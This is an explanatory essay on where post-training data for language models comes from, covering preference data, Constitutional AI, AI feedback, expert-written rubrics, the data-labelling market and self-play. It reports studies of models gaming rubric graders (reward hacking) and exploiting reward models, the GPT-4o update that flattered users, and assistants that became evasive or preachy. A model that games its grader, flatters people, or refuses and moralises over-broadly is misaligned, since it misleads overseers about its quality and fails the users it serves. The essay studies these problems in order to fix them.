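Developers now get most demonstrations from models. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert judges that strong models write better answers than most people can provide at scale, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. People therefore contribute to this stage mostly indirectly, through the human data used to train those models, though they still write many of the prompts.

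### Turning choices into scores

Someone has to write a good answer before a model can imitate it. Comparing two answers is far easier, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, and the preferred answer doesn't have to be correct. If both contain mistakes, the model can still learn from the choice which is less bad.

For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. Four responses make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so the rankings contain about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, although many pairs from the same ranking share a response.

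The usual link between these choices and a reward model's scores is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Suppose a plain explanation of the moon landing scores 2.3 and a technical one scores 1.3. The gap is 1, and $e^{-1}$ is 0.368, so the probability is 1/1.368, or 0.731. The reward model predicts that 73 per cent of judges would choose the plain explanation. If the gap were 2, the prediction would be 88 per cent, and if the scores were equal, it would be 50 per cent.

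Training then works much as it does for next tokens. The penalty is −log₂ 0.731, or 0.45 bits, if the judge chooses the plain explanation, and 1.89 bits if the judge chooses the technical one, in which case the update narrows the gap between the two scores. The penalty depends only on that gap, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.

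The reward models were trained on the choices of one group of contractors. They predicted that group's choices 72.4 per cent of the time and other contractors' choices 69.6 per cent of the time. Two contractors agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, so a reward model matched a contractor's choice about as often as another contractor did.

In the last stage, the language model answers another 31,000 prompts, for which people supply no labels at all. Each response *y* to a prompt *x* earns its score minus a penalty:

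$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction compares the response's probability under the model in training with its probability under the model that learned only from demonstrations. β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, training could lead the model towards strange responses that the reward model overrates because nobody compared any responses like them.

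People preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, which had the same 175 billion parameters, 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. People chose InstructGPT over the model trained on demonstrations alone 73 per cent of the time, which is the best measure of what preferences added. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21 per cent against 41).

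The reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public tests, including HellaSwag, and Ouyang and colleagues had to mix in more pretraining text to recover most of the loss.

### Comparisons go out of date

A developer can't collect comparisons once and use them for every later model. Writing style differs between families of models, and comparisons are thought to help most when the responses come from the model in training or a close relative. Lambert describes a small contract with a data vendor that costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches for six weeks, where much of the early data will probably be discarded. Llama 2's developers collected preferences in 14 stages.

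If people supplied no new preferences, the old comparisons would still exist, but more and more of them would be between kinds of answers that newer models no longer give.

### Constitutional AI

With *AI feedback*, a model makes the comparisons instead of a person. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the approach and describes how Anthropic used it to make an assistant less harmful. Anthropic started from a model that human preferences had already made helpful, to the point that it would assist with dangerous requests.

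1. The helpful model answers a request designed to provoke a harmful response. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app (an invented one).
2. The developers add an instruction to criticise the answer according to a written principle. The model responds that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. The model rewrites its answer to take account of the criticism, and now advises against the hacking and explains why. The developers repeat the second and third steps with principles drawn at random, for four revisions in all.
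4. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request. A judge model reads both, together with a principle, and its probabilities for "A" and "B" become the label. One principle asks for the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.
6. A reward model trains on these labels, and reinforcement learning proceeds as it did for InstructGPT.

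The criticisms in the second step were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful. Skipping the criticism made no noticeable difference with large models. The models had apparently learned enough about harm in earlier training to apply a principle directly.

Bai and colleagues say that a list of principles provides the only human oversight. This holds for the labels about harm, but people supplied a good deal of the rest:

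| Ingredient | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Comparisons for harmlessness | A model (182,831) |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | People (135,296) |
| Harmful requests used for revisions | People (42,496) and a model imitating examples (140,335) |
| Principles | Researchers: 16 for revisions and 16 for comparisons |
| Sample criticisms, revisions and labels | Researchers, to show the models the format |
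| The judge's knowledge | Pretraining on human text |

No principle explains what a wise or polite person is like, so the judge has to rely on what people have written about wisdom and manners. Researchers wrote a one-sentence principle, but its effect depends on the enormous amount of human data the judge was trained on.

Written principles are easier to correct than human labels. After too much training, the models became preachy and told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", sometimes in reply to unsuitable questions. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. To make the same correction with human labels, they would have had to commission new comparisons.

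Crowdworkers judged the result less harmful than a model trained on human labels about harm, but their instructions differed from those given to the people who had labelled that model's training data. The labellers had been choosing the less harmful answer, and a bare refusal is hard to beat by that standard. The crowdworkers were told to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were harmless. The model trained on human labels therefore lost partly because it had learned to give the kind of answer the earlier instructions favoured.

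### Human and AI labels compared

A fairer test changes only who labels the data. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 on the same comparisons, labelled either by people or by the largest PaLM 2. People then judged the finished models.

| Model | Summaries preferred to baseline | Helpful replies preferred to baseline | Replies judged harmless |
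|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without preference training | – | – | 64% |
| Human labels | 73% | 64% | 76% |
| AI labels | 71% | 63% | 88% |

The differences for summaries and helpful replies were not statistically significant, and people split almost evenly when they compared the two trained models directly. AI labels did significantly better on harmlessness.

For summaries, Lee and colleagues tested the AI judge only on pairs where the human annotator had been confident, and it made the same choice as the annotator 78 per cent of the time. An earlier estimate put agreement between people on the same collection at 73 to 77 per cent, but the judge's pairs were presumably easier, so these figures don't show that it is as good as a person. Without the confidence filter, the judge's best agreement was 69 per cent on helpfulness and 72 per cent on harmlessness.

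Even a mediocre judge helped improve the model being trained. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 62.7 per cent of the summaries, yet people preferred a model trained on its labels to the baseline 68 per cent of the time. In another test, an exact copy of the model from the start of training scored the model's replies directly. People preferred the trained model's replies 66 per cent of the time. This improvement came from rating the model's answers with knowledge it already had, without a stronger teacher.

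These experiments covered short summaries and chat, with models from 2023. Both the judges and the answers they judge have improved since then. According to Lambert, later research that tested a wider range of tasks, including reasoning, supports sending difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. He adds that no study has established the right balance between the two across a broad range of tasks.

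Price explains much of the appeal of AI feedback. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs $1 or more, sometimes over $10, while one from a model costs less than a cent. Leading companies still buy human preference data and regard it as a competitive advantage. They may have found benefits that academic tests miss, but they don't publish the results that would show this.

### Errors that do not cancel

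Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. Suppose five people each independently pick the better answer 75 per cent of the time. Their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, because their mistakes partly cancel. If an AI judge always overrates long answers, asking it five times doesn't remove that bias. Lee and colleagues tried averaging several rounds of reasoning from their judge, and its agreement with people went down.

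Some biases in AI judges are easy to correct. Judges tend to favour an answer because it comes first or second, and small models do this more, so Lee and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Lambert also reports that judges prefer their own responses to those of other models. This bias is harder to correct because swapping the order doesn't affect it. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* reports that judges are also hard to calibrate, unstable, and sensitive to the wording of the rubric, the list of grading criteria. It proposes combining several judges with different rubrics.

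A small amount of human data can also correct a large amount of AI data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes ways to do this with guarantees of recovering human preferences. For example, an AI judge might choose the longer answer in 70 per cent of pairs, while people who label 1,000 of the same pairs choose it in 55 per cent. The developer can then lower the scores of long answers until the reward model favours length only as much as people do. This works for any bias the developer thinks to measure. Lee and colleagues simply combined AI and human labels, and saw no improvement over human labels alone.

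### Approval and quality

People often approve of answers for bad reasons, yet the discussion so far treats their choices as the standard for AI judges to meet. Lambert lists several known biases in human labels. Annotators can give too much weight to the opening of an answer, and they tend to reward length, familiar formatting and agreement with their own opinions. Because annotators share these biases, collecting more labels doesn't remove them, and human data is "low bias" only by comparison.

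Rating answers one at a time can also produce overall behavior that nobody wanted. Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and each choice was defensible. But the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation.

Another weakness of ratings from ordinary users is that the person who rates the answer also asked the question. Someone who is told their business plan is brilliant will probably be pleased, and may not learn otherwise for months. Lambert mentions a proposal, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, to have different people write the prompts and judge the responses. A paid annotator would have no stake in the business plan. But splitting the roles is impractical for long conversations, where someone must choose each reply before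 the conversation can continue, and impossible with a thumbs-up button.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. The company said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

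The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and does not report retraining the model without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the ratings caused.

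User ratings can be a useful signal at one weight and suddenly do harm at a higher one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the ratings have a weight of 1, the honest answer has the higher total, 1.5 to 1.2. If they have a weight of 3, the flattering answer does, 2.8 to 2.5. Below a weight of 2, the ratings can improve other aspects of the answers without changing which of these two scores higher, so a test at such a weight would reveal nothing wrong.

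OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The new version did well on automatic tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users. That trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal used to train the model, so it was poorly suited to detecting a fault in that signal. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users seemed to like it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

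OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but a rule has no effect unless training or testing applies it, and here the ratings favoured sycophancy. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give long-term satisfaction more weight, and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It kept using user data, and in 2026 it still listed ChatGPT use among its data sources for GPT-6 Astra.

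### Which judgments still need people?

Models now write most demonstrations, and they can apply a stated standard to far more answers than people could read. A judge model can usually assess whether a summary leaves out the main point of a post, or whether a reply helps someone break into a network. People are still needed to check the judge. An agreement rate such as 78 per cent can be calculated only because people labelled the same pairs, and a developer who stopped collecting human labels would not know whether a new judge was better or only more consistent.

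Questions about what people want are harder to hand over, because people want different things. Suppose 70 per cent of users prefer short answers and 30 per cent prefer long ones, each by a score gap of 2. Short answers then win 65 per cent of all comparisons, and a single reward model fits this with a gap of 0.63 in favour of short answers. That gap describes neither group, and more labels wouldn't change it. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model always has irreducible error when preferences come from a mixture of groups like this. Reinforcement learning can make this worse by pushing the model towards short answers for everyone.

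The choice of judges therefore matters, as well as their accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked it about as much as those who had, but both groups came from the same vendors. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. It concluded that no single default could suit them all and proposed letting users choose among several personalities.

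An AI judge could stand in for each group if someone described the group's preferences, but it would predict those preferences from text written before its training cutoff. People's wishes also change as they use the models. OpenAI says that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice in 2025 than a year earlier. A developer can learn only from those people how much comfort they want along with the truth.

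## Who sets the tasks and decides what counts as success?

A preference between two answers doesn't record the reason for it. People can write their reasons down as a standard, and much of the expert work that developers now buy is writing such standards and the tasks that go with them.

### From writing answers to setting tasks

An automatic verifier can test code or check a formal proof, but it can't judge a legal memo or a diagnosis. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to define in detail what it means to do a job well.

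The feature follows a former content marketer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who joined a project run by the data company Mercor. Several hundred people were inventing questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took several hours. The answer gives a model one example of a good response, and the list can also be used to grade responses its author didn't anticipate.

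Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, belongs to a Mercor team of 40 that writes tasks based on fictional cases, according to El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*. In one task, the model must write a primary school pupil's social and developmental history using interview notes, school records and a medical report. A separate team reviews the model's answers.

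For jobs done on a computer, developers also want an *environment*, a simulated workplace where a model can practise without touching a real company's records. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor bought Deeptune, a company whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. A program can check whether the model issued a refund in the simulated accounts, but someone still has to decide, based on the company's policy, whether it should have. Foody argues that models lack this kind of knowledge. His company sells it, but his point is sound, since a model can't deduce one firm's refund policy from general text.

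### How a rubric becomes a reward

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria. In the version used by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a grader model decides whether each criterion is true of a response, and the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion *k*, which is negative if the criterion describes something the response should avoid, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds the criterion true of the response and 0 otherwise.

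Suppose a landlord texts a tenant to say she must move out by Friday, and she asks a model whether she has to. A lawyer writes three criteria and one penalty for grading the answers, and the model produces two responses. The first is a 900-word essay on tenancy law that never answers her question. The second begins with "No", explains that the landlord needs a court order, and gives the number of an advice service.

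| Criterion | Weight | Essay | Direct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that eviction requires a court order | 5 | True | True |
| Explains that notice periods depend on local law | 3 | True | False |
| Recommends a lawyer or advice service | 2 | True | True |
| Cites a law that doesn't exist | −4 | False | False |
| **Reward** | | 14/14 = 1.00 | 11/14 = 0.79 |

Training on these rewards would make the model more likely to write essays. The lawyer probably assumed that any response would answer the question, and would have to think of adding a criterion for telling the tenant that she can stay past Friday. With a weight of 5, that criterion would reverse the order: the essay would score 0.74 and the reply 0.84.

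### Rubrics compared with ratings and demonstrations

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether rubrics make better training data than the alternatives. They work at Scale AI, which sells human data and so has an interest in the answer. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others. The grader read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than adding up weights by formula.

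| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Ratings without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Ratings by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Ratings with a physician's rubric | 34.8% |

Imitating expert answers gave the worst result, which helps explain why developers ask experts for more than answers. But the test gives training with rubrics an advantage, because it also scores responses against physicians' rubrics. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded responses in both training and testing, so a model could raise its score by learning that grader's weaknesses. This is less likely to explain the gains of up to 7 per cent on GPQA, whose multiple-choice questions have an answer key.

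The criteria also had to fit the question. Models did worse when Gunjal and colleagues used the same generic criteria, such as being concise, for every prompt.

### Higher scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, studied the grader's weaknesses directly. They trained models on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the grader. Three leading models from different companies then checked the grading. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied but all three checkers rejected.

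With the weak grader, the rejected share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. In about a third of all wrongly credited cases, the response met only one part of a multi-part criterion. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the reward from its own grader kept rising. With the strong grader, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend.

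Better grading did not solve the problem illustrated by the tenant's essay. The three checkers compared the medical model trained with the strong grader against the original model. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but without it, they preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

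The likely cause is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can often earn credit for safety by adding a stock sentence about consulting a doctor. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with differently weighted rubrics, so they have shown only a correlation. The checkers also disliked long answers, and patients may feel differently about them.

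A partial remedy is to drop a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that the model can't keep optimising for the same list. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found that dropping 30 to 50 per cent worked best. Developers can also combine rubrics with automatic checks. In mathematics, a check of the final answer accepts a correct result reached by faulty reasoning, but a rubric can penalise the faulty steps. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which training on both kinds of reward worked better than training on either alone.

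### Tests as human data

Developers test a new model to judge whether it has improved, and people write many of the tests. Physicians wrote the criteria for each of the 5,000 conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench, covering matters such as accuracy, safety and communication. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, takes a similar approach to office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work in 44 occupations, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks with an automatic grading service.

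Automatic graders can apply such criteria about as consistently as people do. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their three checkers with human graders in medicine and science. The checkers scored between 79 and 81 on a 100-point measure that weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally, which is within the range reported for agreement between human experts. However, the same checkers reversed their overall preference without the rubric, so high agreement on whether a response meets each criterion doesn't show that the rubric contains the right criteria.

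In some fields, experts can't agree on a list of criteria. Gold reports in *This doctor is training AI to do her job* that Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics for a funnier model. Foody told her that people disagree about what is funny and that he would need experts in the humour of each place.

A test also stops being a fair measure of a model once the model has trained on it. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, so only the conversations they had held back could test it fairly. A developer who trains on human-written tests therefore has to keep buying new ones.

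### The market for expert data

Mercor's revenue gives some idea of the demand. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025, according to documents seen by The Information (*Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*). About 91 per cent came from companies that make foundation models, and Mercor has told investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

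Contractors receive about two thirds of the revenue, according to 茄子's Chinese summary of the same reporting, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). At the annualised revenue of $2 billion it gives for June, that share would be about $3.7 million a day. This is reasonably close to the company's own claim, in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), that it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each.

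Mercor's later claims are harder to check. In November 2026, on the day the company announced new funding at a $20 billion valuation, Foody said sales had reached $250 million in the latest month, as NDTV reports in *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. That gross figure includes the contractors' pay. Foody also writes of more than five million experts in the network "getting paid" to train models. If about 30,000 work in a typical week, that is 0.6 per cent of them, so the five million presumably include many people who have only signed up.

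Recruiters advertise high rates for scarce expertise. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, mentions up to $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer, $170 for a physicist and $120 for a software engineer. A video editor in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* took a job paying up to $45.

Hourly pay is worth less when the work can stop suddenly. Katya was saving for a deposit on a flat when her project stopped, two days after she started. A supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Nolan's *An Existential Threat to Organized Labor's Ability to Help People* reports that workers told New York Magazine that pay for the same tasks had fallen over time, in one case from $30 to $16 an hour. The workers are independent contractors, don't know which company will use their work, and have to install software that monitors them.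 Many have few alternatives. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates.

The monitoring is partly meant to protect the quality of the data. A Mercor spokeswoman told Mint that some contractors had been caught using AI to critique AI. Data sold as expert judgment can therefore contain another model's output.

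### Does human data cost more than computing?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang compare the total estimated 2024 revenue of the main data-labelling companies with the cost of the computing used to train six leading models released that year. They find that the data cost about 3.1 times as much.

The suppliers' revenue includes work for any customer and any model, but the computing costs include only the final training run of each released model. Zhu and Kang say that they leave out earlier research and data centre construction. Their result therefore concerns the extra cost of one more training run and doesn't show that developers spend more on people than on hardware.

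They also report that data costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, mostly because Mercor grew from almost nothing. The whole market can hardly have grown that much, because even if it was worth $2 billion in 2024, an 88-fold rise would mean it was worth only $23 million in 2023.

In the first of their two case studies, MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 examples for reinforcement learning. At an assumed $100 each, human-made examples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. In the second, SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used $360 of computing and 600 examples, which would cost $60,000 at the same price. Human examples cost more than computing as long as each one costs more than $3.57 for MiniMax-M1 or 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL. Several hours of a lawyer's time cost far more than that, but MiniMax didn't publish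 its labelling costs, and a developer who gets examples from another model could pay less.

None of this includes the unpaid work of everyone who wrote the pretraining text. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* estimates what it would have cost to pay people to produce the training sets of 64 language models, and argues that this should be the largest expense in making a model.

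### What can models take over?

At these prices, developers have good reason to let models write the rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues tried this in their HealthBench experiment. When the model was given a reference answer, its rubrics led to a score of 35.9 per cent, about the same as the physicians' rubrics (34.8). Without a reference answer, the score was 32.0. A model can apparently turn a good answer into criteria as well as a physician can, but it does worse when it also has to work out what a good answer would be.

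Model-written rubrics may also have gaps that a trained model can exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) presents a method for repairing such gaps before training. As with preferences, people still have to check the grader, along with whether the reference answers are correct and whether higher-scoring responses are actually better. Simulated workplaces need a similar check. In *Absolute Zero*, a Python interpreter could verify the answers to puzzles that a model had invented, but an interpreter can't verify that an invented payroll department works like a real one.

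If models wrote and graded every test, errors they shared would go unnoticed. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 of 100 facts, and its grader is also wrong about 10 per cent of facts, independently of the model. Assume too that when both are wrong about a fact, they give the same wrong answer. The grader rejects 9 of the 10 wrong answers and, by mistake, 9 of the 90 right ones, so the reported score is 82. If the grader is instead wrong about exactly the same 10 facts as the model, the reported score is 100, although the model is no more accurate. A developer who chose models by this test would pick the ones whose answers best matched the grader's.

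Using a different grader would help only if it made different mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak grader wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but both graders made the various types of mistake in almost the same proportions. They acknowledge that their three checkers, which are also models, could share some of these failings. Running a program avoids part of the problem, since a crash will show up regardless of the grader's output. But the tests cover only the cases their author thought of, and a model that left out leap years when writing a calendar program might leave them out again when writing the tests.

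## Can a pretrained model improve without human examples or tasks?

In subjects where a program can check the answer, developers can train a model without showing it any worked solutions. They can also let the model write the problems. Both methods have raised scores considerably, but always in models already trained on human text.

### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

The best-known demonstration is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started with its pretrained model V3-Base, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic that had known answers or tests. A short template required the model to write its reasoning before its answer but did not specify how to reason.

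In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. A program compared the final answers with the key or ran the code against test cases, and gave a further reward for the right format. DeepSeek avoided reward models here because long training tends to exploit their faults. The update then depends on how each attempt's reward $r_i$ compares with the other attempts at the same problem:

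$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem because every attempt has the same reward. The base model must therefore succeed occasionally before training. If it succeeds 2 per cent of the time, there is a 28 per cent chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right.

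After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. The responses grew much longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although DeepSeek had rewarded only correct answers and correct formatting. Accuracy and length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length late in training, so the extra room to reason probably helped.

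### Why R1 brought examples back

R1-Zero's rewards did nothing to keep its reasoning readable, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. It was also weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore began training the full R1 model with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It also added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

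DeepSeek then had the model generate many solutions, kept the best and mixed them with material on other subjects for fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that this fine-tuning set had about 800,000 samples. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because more training on them could lead the model to exploit the reward models.

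Even at this stage, a model made many of the judgments. DeepSeek-V3 compared the responses in the 66,000 pairs used to train the helpfulness reward model. But the prompts came from public collections and from users who had agreed to share their data, and written guidelines defined which responses were safe.

### Letting the model set the problems

R1-Zero still needed problems with answers. In *Absolute Zero*, the model both proposes and solves puzzles that consist of a program, an input and an output.

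1. The proposer receives a few earlier problems and a request for something different, and writes a program with an input.
2. Python runs the program twice, to rule out random results, and records the output. Programs that crash or use certain risky libraries are out.
3. The solver receives part of the problem and supplies the rest. For a program that returns the second-smallest number in a list, it might have to predict the output for [5, 2, 9], find a list that gives 5, or write the program from a few inputs and outputs.
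4. Python checks the answer, and an update trains the model in both roles.

The collection began with a single program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say that the model could have started without it. If the solver succeeds in a fraction *s* of its attempts, the proposer earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

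A problem that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and an impossible one earns nothing.

This training raised the programming version of Qwen2.5 7B's average on three programming tests from 56.6 to 61.6. Its average on six mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs. Its combined score of 50.4 was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model of this size, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems.

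That comparison overstates the advantage of self-play, because the earlier model started from the ordinary version of Qwen. From the same starting point, *Absolute Zero* reached only about 46.8, while training on curated problems reached 48.6. Its lead therefore depended on a starting model with more training on code. With Llama 3.1 8B, self-play raised the combined score from 16.0 to 19.2, while curated problems raised it to 20.5.

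### Rewards without an answer key

Essays can't be graded by running Python code, so Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) use a reward model in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*. A *Challenger* gets a higher reward for writing instructions that the *Solver* answers badly, and the Solver gets a higher reward for better answers. The main version adds a score from a frozen copy of the starting model, based on seven criteria such as whether the instruction is clear and the response is useful.

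*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses no separate judge. For arithmetic and algebra, the model answers each of its own questions four times and is rewarded for answers that match the most common one. For programming, it writes five tests along with each problem.

| Method | Starting model | Source of reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B Coder | Python | Combined score from 40.2 to 50.4 |
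| Kuba and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Reward model and the starting model's own scores | Wins 40.6% of comparisons with the starting model |
| Chen and colleagues, arithmetic | Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | Most common answer | Multiplication from 79.1% to 94.8% |
| Chen and colleagues, algebra | Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | Most common answer | Linear equations from 44.0% to 60.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, programming | Qwen2.5 Coder 3B Instruct | The model's own tests | Programming problems from 32.0% to 39.1% |

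The win rate of 40.6 per cent is an improvement because ties count separately, and the starting model would win only a third of comparisons with itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward model and an existing set of instructions reached 40.9 per cent, so the instructions the model wrote itself were almost as useful. Human preferences still influenced training through the reward model, and Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of its scores limits how much the method can improve a model.

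In the algebra experiment, rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the right format raised accuracy from 44.0 to 55.3 per cent. That is 11 of the 16 points gained, so some of the improvement had little to do with algebra. Chen and colleagues also report the best test score during each run, which makes the results look somewhat better than if they had fixed the stopping point in advance.

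### Where self-play stalls or drifts

Training that rewards the most common answer can reinforce a common mistake. One problem the model generated was 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The printed solution rounds 3.69 down to 3 and gets 235, but the correct answer is about 235.7. If the model had made the same mistake in most of its attempts, training would have made the mistake more frequent. Chen and colleagues warn that nothing in the method can correct this kind of error.

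A reward model has other weaknesses. In Kuba and colleagues' experiments with an earlier reward model, the Solver learned to answer most instructions in Python, even when code didn't help. The additional quality score prevented such failures, but the instructions could still become odd. After 1,000 iterations, the Challenger generated a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a 12-litre scuba tank. Further self-play after ordinary reinforcement learning raised the overall win rate from 40.9 to 43.1 per cent but lowered performance on Koala, a set of typical chatbot questions.

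A reliable checker prevents wrong answers from earning rewards, but it doesn't ensure that the problems are worth solving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and tried to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible. A Conjecturer wrote practice theorems, and a Solver tried to prove them.

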